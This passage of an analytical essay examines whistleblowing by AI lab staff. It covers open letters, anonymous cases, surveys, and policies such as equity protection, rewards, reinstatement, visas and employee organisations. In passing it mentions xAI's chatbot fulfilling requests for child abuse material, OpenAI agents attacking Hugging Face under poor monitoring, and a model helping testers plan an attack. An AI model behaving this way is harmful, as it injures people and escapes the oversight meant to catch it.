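This doesn't prove that staff at these labs can speak freely. An employee who fears her managers can safely sign a statement that her chief executive has signed, so her signature doesn't distinguish a tolerant lab from a punitive one. Suppose we think a lab is equally likely to be either, and we see how one randomly chosen employee responds to two letters. The percentages in the first two columns are invented.

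| Letter | Chance she signs at a tolerant lab | Chance she signs at a punitive lab | Chance the lab is tolerant, given that she signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management supports it | 30% | 28% | 52% |
| Management opposes it | 10% | 1% | 91% |

Her signature on the endorsed letter barely moves our estimate from 50%, and a thousand such signatures add much less evidence than they seem to, because the same endorsement encouraged all of them.

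The companies' support could result from staff pressure. If so, the statement would be evidence for Scott Alexander's view that researchers have power when they act together. But several of the most senior people at these companies signed, and the signatories made their request to the US government. None of their employers had to give up a product, a contract or any control over staff.

Some people went further in the site's public comments. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's pursuit of systems smarter than humans "insane and suicidal". Both published strong criticism under their own names, but it concerned a race that was already public knowledge.

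Signing the statement did not protect employees from consequences for other conduct. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang signed by name, and OpenAI dismissed them two months later, though there is no sign that the statement was the reason.

The list also gives reason not to read too much into anonymity. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267, or 24%, withheld their names even though several of their own leaders had publicly made the same request. Some may have feared a manager who disagreed with those leaders, and others may have wanted to protect a visa or avoid online abuse. In the Right to Warn letter, four of the five current employees who signed withheld their names. The gap between 24% and 80% may be better evidence of fear of employers than either figure alone, though the 80% comes from only five people.

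Staff who signed "We Will Not Be Divided", the letter against the Pentagon's demands in early 2026, took a greater risk. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they urged Google and OpenAI to refuse those demands. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept them at the time, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Just over 100 OpenAI employees signed, about a third as many as signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, which fits the idea that management's support matters.

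At Google the pattern was reversed, with nearly 1,000 employees signing the Pentagon letter and only 191 signing the later statement. Google's staff have protested against military work for years, so the subject may have mattered more to them than their managers' opinion did. Fear didn't stop those who signed the letter from opposing a deal their company wanted.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases

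AIWI set out to find every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and identified more than 70. By March 2026 it had published the 22 that concerned AI safety or the frontier companies. Six involve named people and 16 anonymous sources. AIWI relied on public information and invited the whistleblowers to comment, though not all replied. It didn't contact the companies, so their side appears only where they had already given it.

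The six named people are Kokotajlo and the five other technology workers discussed in the section on dismissal, whose later careers ranged from founding an organisation to unemployment. Most raised their concerns internally first. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google for clarification about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, before he resigned. Timnit Gebru's manager had approved her research on AI risks before Google executives blocked its publication, and the company then pushed her out. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and faced surveillance and sanctions, according to AIWI.

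AIWI reports that all six cases had some effect on the company. Warnings that achieve nothing are much less likely to become public, so an insider's own chance of success is probably lower than these cases suggest. Kokotajlo is also the only one of the six who warned about OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Most of the others warned about much larger and older employers.

The sixteen anonymous cases come from a larger group of 30 that AIWI selected and tracked between March 2025 and February 2026. By my count of its descriptions, seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. (AIWI's summary says six and five for the first two, which would leave the total two short.)

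One of these cases resembles a warning a safety researcher might give. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. They said testers sometimes examined earlier versions of a model instead of the one OpenAI released. In an earlier six-month testing period, testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

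In another case, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for child sexual abuse material, some of which the company's chatbot had fulfilled. They were annotators, who label data, and probably had much less equity than researchers. Their number also gave them some protection, because it is hard for a company to single out one source among 30.

AIWI notes that these sixteen cases from a single year outnumber the named cases it documented over nearly a decade, and one of its partner organisations says people chose anonymity because they feared retaliation. Fear is a likely reason, but the comparison is uneven because the sixteen include business stories, such as stalled data-centre deals and departures among xAI's founders, for which journalists routinely use unnamed sources. At least three cases rest largely on government officials or federal workers rather than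 lab staff, and the subpoena case involves nonprofit leaders who gave their names.

The anonymous cases show that people inside the labs will take information to journalists despite the contracts. We can't tell from these cases how often employers punish the sources, because nobody outside knows who they were or whether they still have their jobs.

### Interviews and surveys

Gladstone AI, a company that the State Department commissioned to report on AI's risks to national security, conducted the earliest large set of interviews. Its staff spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024). Perrigo doesn't say how many of them worked at a lab.

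One employee complained that an unnamed lab was lax about safety. Another worried that their lab couldn't contain the human-level system it expected to build soon. Many of the technical staff at these companies privately thought a sophisticated attacker could steal their models.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of the people who shared concerns expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they went public. He didn't mention equity or dismissal. This is some of the best evidence that worried employees stay quiet to remain useful, although someone afraid of losing money might prefer to give an interviewer the nobler reason.

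Harris was describing interviews, and Gladstone chose whom to interview and which remarks to report. Gantt mentions an "anonymous survey from 2024" of lab employees, which seems to be the same work. Calling it a survey makes it sound as if Gladstone measured how common these worries were.

AIWI did run a survey. Karl Koch, its founder, described the results to Labenz in August 2025, while responses were still coming in. AIWI had made a separate link for each company and spread the links through its own network, and had also put out a public call. It collected no names or contact details. Koch reported that:

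- roughly half of the respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk
- none was confident that the government would understand a concern and act on it
- more than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers
- 55% worked at a company that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, but didn't know that it existed.

Koch gave these results as percentages but did not give the number of respondents, which matters a lot. If a share p of all lab staff hold a view, everyone in a random sample of n staff will hold it with probability pⁿ. The lowest share that would produce a unanimous sample at least 5% of the time is 74% for 10 respondents and 97% for 100. So if only ten people answered, a quarter of all lab staff might still trust the government to act.

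AIWI's sample wasn't random either. People who know a whistleblowing charity, or answer its public call, may be more worried than their colleagues. They should also know more about where to get help, which makes the 90% figure more striking. Koch also said he was rephrasing the respondents he quoted, so the prediction quoted earlier, that official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences", may not be in the insider's exact words.

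Recruiting lab staff for this research is difficult. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels, according to Transformer.

AIWI launched a second survey in 2026, for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Coventry University's ethics board approved it. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer and removes inconsistent responses. It promises that it collects no metadata, but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to check that respondents are genuine. It may mean two different kinds of data, but the apparent contradiction could easily deter a nervous employee from taking part. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

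### How the three explanations fare

If employees stay silent because they would lose too much by speaking, warnings should come mainly from people whose money is safe or already lost. The Right to Warn signatures fit this well, and so does Labenz's own experience. He tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outsider before its release, took his concerns about the testing to the board, and says OpenAI removed him from the project for doing so. He told Koch that he had been in a relatively easy position because his income didn't depend on OpenAI and he had no equity to lose.

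Fear of blacklisting gets less support. "Pacing the Frontier" lists a Daniel M Ziegler and a William Saunders at Anthropic. Two former OpenAI employees with almost the same names signed the Right to Warn letter. If they are the same people, as seems likely, a frontier lab has hired three of OpenAI's critics, including Jan Leike. But that is only one company, and it has reason to welcome people who are unhappy with OpenAI.

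The second explanation, that researchers have power and mostly agree with their companies, fits the evidence of general alarm about AI better. Hubinger and Marks said frightening things under their own names and don't seem to have suffered for it. But if staff were simply content, their private and public opinions should match, and Coxon wrote that senior people who choose careful words for the press express fear in private. The gap seems to have narrowed since the Gladstone interviews, now that lab leaders openly discuss the danger. A statement about the whole industry can't show whether staff have private complaints about their own employer's conduct.

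Legal uncertainty is clearly common. Koch described a former Google employee who raised concerns about research misconduct and lost their job. The employee had happened to use the word "fraud" in an email, which helped bring the complaint under whistleblower law, and they eventually reached a settlement. Few people would know to use that word. Still, the 55% who didn't know about their company's policy weren't necessarily silenced by ignorance, since an engineer who has never seen anything alarming has no reason to look it up.

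I think employees are reluctant to accuse an employer by name mostly because they fear financial or career harm, while much of the silence among safety staff comes from wanting to keep their influence. The evidence on visas is too thin to support a conclusion, because the results Koch described don't separate visa holders from citizens.

### Why nobody can count the people who stayed silent

To work out what share of lab employees with something to warn about have spoken up, we would need to know how many had something to warn about and how many of them warned. We know about only some of the warnings, and almost nothing about how many people had reason to give one. Suppose 20 people have given serious warnings. That would be 80% of those who saw a serious danger if 25 people saw one, but only 1% if 2,000 did. Koch roughly estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to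 frontier AI to notice the most critical problems, but he doesn't claim to know how many have noticed one.

Even comparisons between groups require these totals. Seven former and four current OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and more than 2,000 by December 2024, so the four were between 0.2% and 0.5% of its staff. If there were about 500 former employees, the seven were 1.4% of them, and former staff were roughly three to seven times as likely to sign, a larger difference than the counts alone suggest.

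That ratio still doesn't measure how fear affects people who stay. Kokotajlo and Coxon left because they were worried, so former staff probably included more worried people than current staff did. Suppose 10% of former employees and 2% of current ones were worried enough to sign, and leaving made nobody freer to speak, so one in seven of the worried people in each group signed. About 1.4% of former staff and 0.3% of current staff would then have signed, which is close to the real figures.

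Warnings that work can also stay out of public view. If an evaluator tells her manager about a failed test and the manager delays the release, no journalist may ever hear of it. A lab with excellent internal channels and a lab where everyone is terrified could therefore both produce no public warnings. The public learned that two OpenAI employees had complained about poor monitoring only after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

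The study of US federal employees in the previous section avoided much of this problem by asking everyone whether they had seen wrongdoing and what they did about it. AIWI's 2026 survey asks lab staff about concerns they could raise and what stops them, so it could give a first estimate for AI. It would still miss anyone too frightened to answer.

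## Which measures would lower the cost of warning

An employee who stays quiet to protect her equity needs different help from one who fears losing her visa or her friends. The table lists the main measures, the pressures each one addresses, and their status in late November 2026.

| Measure | Pressure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that keep equity separate from speech | Money | Some labs have promised parts of this |
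| Equal access to share sales for former staff | Money | OpenAI promised it in 2024 and has partly delivered |
| Legal defence funds | Money | Available |
| Rewards of 10–30% of a penalty | Money | In force for securities law, only proposed for AI safety |
| Reinstatement and back pay | Money and careers | In force under some older laws, pending in the federal AI bill |
| Anonymous reporting | Careers | California requires large labs to offer it internally |
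| Matched reporting | Careers and loyalty | Available from a nonprofit |
| A longer grace period | Visas | Not adopted, and the government has proposed abolishing the existing 60 days |
| Work permission during a retaliation claim | Visas | Proposed by campaigners |
| S visas for AI witnesses | Visas | The visa exists, but not for safety warnings as such |
| Employee organisations | Loyalty | Legal, and staff have begun to organise |

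Several of the proposals depend on Congress. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has the support of 22 groups, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte has split the Great American AI Act, whose draft included its own whistleblower protections, into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September he thought the bills could be recombined in time for a December vote.

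### Equity and share sales

A lab could write into its equity agreements that nothing an employee says about risk can affect her vested units or her right to sell them. The lab would lose nothing by doing this unless it wanted to punish someone, and the employee wouldn't need to win a lawsuit to benefit.

If a lab could not cancel units itself, it could still sue an engineer who gave a rival the design of its next model, though it might object that she would keep her millions. It would have to prove the breach to a judge or arbitrator. When a lab can cancel units itself, the employee has to sue instead.

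Grassley's bill would deal with part of the problem, because employees could not sign away their rights under it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) objects that this does little for people whom an agreement has already scared into silence. It recommends copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede reports to the SEC, whether or not anyone was deterred.

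A company may want to use share sales to keep its current staff, and giving former employees equal access would make that harder. But unvested equity already gives current staff a reason to stay, and if buyers don't offer enough money for all the eligible stock, a lab can cut everyone's sale by the same proportion. In December 2024, SoftBank's money covered four-fifths of the eligible OpenAI stock. If OpenAI had cut everyone's sale by a fifth, a former employee with $8 million of stock could have sold $6.4 million, whereas the actual rules guaranteed her only $2 million.

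The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", so a former employee might have a claim if a lab excluded them from a sale because of a protected warning.

### Who pays the lawyers

Legal fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*. An employee who won under the federal bill would recover her fees, but she would have to pay them upfront and normally wouldn't get them back if she lost.

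AIWI lists three nonprofits that give free legal advice and can make grants before the bills arrive. Psst and The Signals Network can also help with living costs, security and mental health care. LASST, which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, pays only legal costs in US cases, including advice before a disclosure and help answering a subpoena. According to AIWI's *LASST*, whistleblowers don't have to show financial need. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked the fund "Inactive" in April 2026, so it may no longer be open.

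The funds choose their cases, and they don't usually cover living expenses for long. They also matter less to people with a lot of equity, since a $200,000 legal bill is only about two months of vesting for the hypothetical engineer. Legal fees could be a much bigger obstacle for people like the xAI annotators, who probably had little equity.

### Rewards

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. Beri and Baker recommend something similar for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage because AI staff may be giving up lucrative careers. In their 30 cases, only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, but the prospect of money played some part in eight cases. Beri and Baker would keep the reward below the penalty, because otherwise an employee and her company could arrange a violation, pay the fine and split the profit.

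Rewards could attract false tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they fail, although an office needs enough staff to reject them. Money might also displace the moral motives that Beri and Baker found in at least 87% of their cases. They report that experiments on this have had conflicting results, but still think rewards do more good than harm.

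For AI safety, the larger problem is in the arithmetic:

reward = percentage × penalty

If the company broke no law, there is no penalty, so an award of 30% of the penalty would be zero. An employee who reported a dangerous but legal model would risk her career for no reward.

Even where there is a law, the penalty may be too small to fund an adequate reward. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. California doesn't offer a reward, but if it paid 30% of the penalty, the reward would be at most $300,000 per violation. To replace the engineer's $3 million of unvested equity, a 30% reward would require a $10 million penalty, and a 10% reward would require a $30 million penalty.

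Older laws could still cover some warnings. AIWI's *Contact Hub* suggests the SEC might be interested in restrictive exit agreements, or in a lab that hid major risks from investors. Legal 500 points to the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud against the federal government and receive a share of the money recovered. The act might apply to a lab that lied about the safety of a model it sold to the Pentagon. AIWI puts the average payment under the act at about $140,000, an amount the engineer earns in equity in six weeks.

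A legislature could instead pay a fixed sum for a well-founded warning about a danger that breaks no law. An official would then have to decide which dangers were real, and experts often disagree about that.

### What the federal bill would be worth to the engineer

Suppose the engineer has a realistic salary of $300,000 on top of her equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median total pay of about $557,000 for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity. After nineteen months the lab dismisses her over a warning that the bill protects. She finds no other work and wins her case two years later.

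By then she has lost $600,000 in salary. She has also lost her $3 million of unvested equity, of which $2.5 million would have vested during the case. The bill would give her:

- her job back, with the seniority she would have had
- twice her back pay, with interest
- compensatory damages, including her legal costs
- "any other appropriate remedy".

The text doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think unvested equity could count as back pay or damages, but describe the case law as thin and contested. In *Shah v. Skillz*, for example, a California court held that stock options are not wages.

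If she has a probability p of winning an amount A after t years, and could earn a return of r elsewhere, her claim is worth

p × A / (1 + r)^t

The last column of the table assumes a 40% chance of winning, a two-year wait and a 5% return.

| How the court treats her unvested equity | What she gets if she wins | What the claim is worth when she is dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the equity | $1.2 million | $0.44 million |
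| It awards the $2.5 million once, and she earns the last $0.5 million after returning | $4.2 million | $1.52 million |
| It doubles the $2.5 million as back pay, and she earns the last $0.5 million after returning | $6.7 million | $2.43 million |

Discounted at the same rate, her losses come to about $3.4 million, so even on the most generous reading she would be about $1 million worse off on average. She would need a 56% chance of winning to break even on that reading and an 89% chance on the middle one. If the court ignored her equity, she would lose money even if she were certain to win.

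These figures leave out interest on the back pay, which would make up for some of the delay, and legal fees, which she would recover only if she won. They also apply only if she can't find work. If she got a job at the same salary after six months, her doubled back pay would fall to about $300,000, because courts generally deduct what a person earned elsewhere. She would still have lost the $3 million of equity, unless her new employer matched it.

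The 40% is a guess, and the early record of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests it could be too high. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that act, according to Gitau and colleagues, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. The AI bill avoids that problem because it covers private companies. But it protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and a lab could argue that whatever it did was an appropriate response.

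Gitau and colleagues would add "equity or equity-like compensation" to the definition of back pay, which would put the engineer in the last row of the table. A lab could fairly object that nobody knows what private shares will be worth, and that doubling them would give some employees a windfall. But most people considering a warning can't be sure of winning, and with a 40% chance, even the double award doesn't cover the engineer's expected loss. Gitau and colleagues also argue that a $600,000 award would matter little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on employee stock.

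### Getting the job back

LawAI argues that banning retaliation is an efficient way to encourage warnings and shows that the government values them. But reinstating an engineer who was fired for warning helps much less after two years, when the model has been released and the engineer's old team may have broken up.

Under the bill, the Labor Department would have 180 days to decide a complaint before the employee could go to court. The bill uses the procedure of an aviation law, which lets the department order reinstatement while a case continues if it finds reasonable cause. That law gives employees only 90 days to file a complaint, so anyone who relied on the six years the bill allows for court action might miss that deadline.

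Gitau and colleagues want the bill to provide for court orders that protect an employee's position during the case, as California law does. A lab would understandably resist restoring access to its newest models for someone it suspects of leaking. A judge could order paid leave instead. The employee would have no access to secrets, but her salary would continue, and her vesting could too if the order covered it. Staying on the payroll could also protect her visa.

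They would also copy a California rule under which a court presumes that a punishment within 90 days of a protected warning was retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise. Sayidali and colleagues describe a disputed dismissal at OpenAI, which fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

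The presumption could help an employee who was about to be fired for good reason and gave a warning to protect herself. An employer should be able to rebut the presumption if it had recorded its complaints about her before she gave the warning.

Another proposal, from Gitau and colleagues, would extend the bill to outside evaluators. Staff at organisations such as METR and Apollo may learn that a lab has misreported a test, but they don't work for the lab, so the bill as drafted probably wouldn't protect them from retaliation by it. The proposal would cover anyone who gets access to a non-public system under a written agreement with a lab. It would also set fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, which is up to $200 million for a lab with $20 billion in revenue.

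### Anonymous and matched reports

A lab can't single out an employee for punishment if it never learns who gave the warning. SB 53 requires large labs to run an anonymous internal channel, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, both of which would let investigators ask follow-up questions.

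Two of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity had their identities exposed. Anonymity can also weaken a later retaliation claim, because a lab that guessed who reported it can say it never knew. Some people are safer giving their names, since any punishment afterwards looks more suspicious.

Psst lets an employee put her concern in an encrypted "Safe", where Psst may match it with concerns from other workers. They can then decide to come forward together, so nobody has to go first and it is harder for the company to treat the complaint as one person's grudge.

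The service only works if other people use it. Suppose nine colleagues saw the same failed test and each has a 5% chance of depositing a report. The chance of at least one match is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

If each had a 20% chance, it would be 87%. If only two people know about a danger, a warning about it may never find a match, and holding the warning until one appears could delay it past the model's release. An employee with an urgent concern would do better to ask a lawyer about reporting it alone.

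### Visas

A longer grace period would help even people who can't prove why they lost their jobs. In the earlier example, a researcher with a 10% chance of a job offer each week had a 53% chance of missing the 60-day deadline. With 180 days, and the same 17 days for paperwork, the chance would fall to about 9%. Extending the period would be politically difficult because everyone on these visas who lost a job would get the extra time, whether or not they had warned anyone, and the government is trying to move in the opposite direction.

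Gitau and colleagues propose something narrower, modelled on an earlier bill, the POWER Act. An employee who gave credible evidence that retaliation had put her immigration status at risk would get permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years. The government could renew both while her complaint was pending. She would get this help when she filed her claim, not after she won it, so it could arrive before she had to leave the country.

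Some people might file weak claims just to stay longer. The proposal tries to prevent this by requiring documents that show both the warning and what the employer did next. Someone who gave her warning in conversation, or whose employer put nothing in writing, would have trouble meeting this requirement. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing when it fired him.

Beri and Baker suggest using S visas, which are for people with important information about crime or terrorism. They have in mind witnesses around the world, such as a worker at a Taiwanese chip factory who knows about smuggling. A law enforcement agency has to request the visa, and Congress limits the total to 250 a year. The visa would be little use to a researcher in San Francisco whose lab had legally released a dangerous model.

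### Employee organisations

An employee who fears betraying her colleagues may find it easier to speak if they join her. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that worried staff should form organisations, and says the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff is already helping them. Even without a formal union, US labour law protects "concerted activity", which can be as little as two employees acting together over their working conditions.

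Such a group could demand better whistleblower protection, more safety staff or outside audits. It could also hold a company to its promises, which would make those promises more believable. Alexander thinks groups at different labs might coordinate. For example, OpenAI's researchers could refuse to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and Anthropic's could promise to do the same, so that neither company would fear losing the race to the other.

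Legal protection for strikes is limited. A company may fire staff who strike over a demand unrelated to working conditions. Alexander doubts that "AI could destroy the world" would count as a complaint about working conditions, because destroying the world would harm everything else just as badly. He thinks researchers' fear that AI will automate their own jobs is more likely to count. Even when a strike is protected, the company may hire permanent replacements. Supervisors have no such protection, which could exclude many senior researchers.

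A formal majority union could force the company to bargain with it, but would have less freedom to campaign on wider issues. Alexander also concedes that his example of coordination between labs may be at the edge of what antitrust law allows. He isn't much troubled by this because he expects AI to advance faster than the courts. An employee who might need a new visa sponsor or a job reference has more reason to worry.

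Alexander points out that the best researchers are hard to replace. This addresses some of these limits, but it helps a large group with famous members more than it helps two junior evaluators.

An organisation meant to relieve pressure on employees could also create it. OpenAI's staff acted together very successfully in November 2023, but this made anyone who disagreed conspicuous. A safety group would be more useful to a lone dissenter if it helped members whose concerns the majority didn't share.

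### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Labs have good reason to worry about what protected employees might disclose. A report on a failed safety test may contain the prompts that defeated the safeguards, or instructions the model gave for making a weapon. Publishing either could cause the harm the employee wanted to prevent. A report could also reveal the design of an unreleased model to rivals, and an employee who only wanted to leak secrets could call the leak a warning.

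The usual safeguard is to limit who may receive the information. The federal bill leaves out journalists, rival labs and independent researchers. But its list of recipients includes all 535 voting members of Congress, and it doesn't require any of them to store a dangerous document securely. The specialist office that Beri and Baker propose would be a safer recipient because it would have its own cybersecurity.

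The bill also limits the kinds of danger and wrongdoing an employee may report, and requires her act to be "lawful". If she copies confidential test files to support her warning, the lab may argue that the copying was unlawful. The existing immunity for trade secrets might not help her, because it covers only reports of suspected violations of law.

Public disclosure is the hardest case. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if official channels had failed or seemed futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They exclude classified information, but most of a lab's dangerous knowledge isn't classified. A narrower rule could protect the engineer if she told a newspaper that the lab had released a model even though it had helped testers plan an attack, but not if she published the prompts. She could still give the prompts to the Attorney General.

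An employee can often get advice before she discloses any secrets. LASST tells people to leave confidential material out of their first message. Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI, lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. If an employee asks about a worrying test result and the experts think it is harmless, she may never need to hand over any files.
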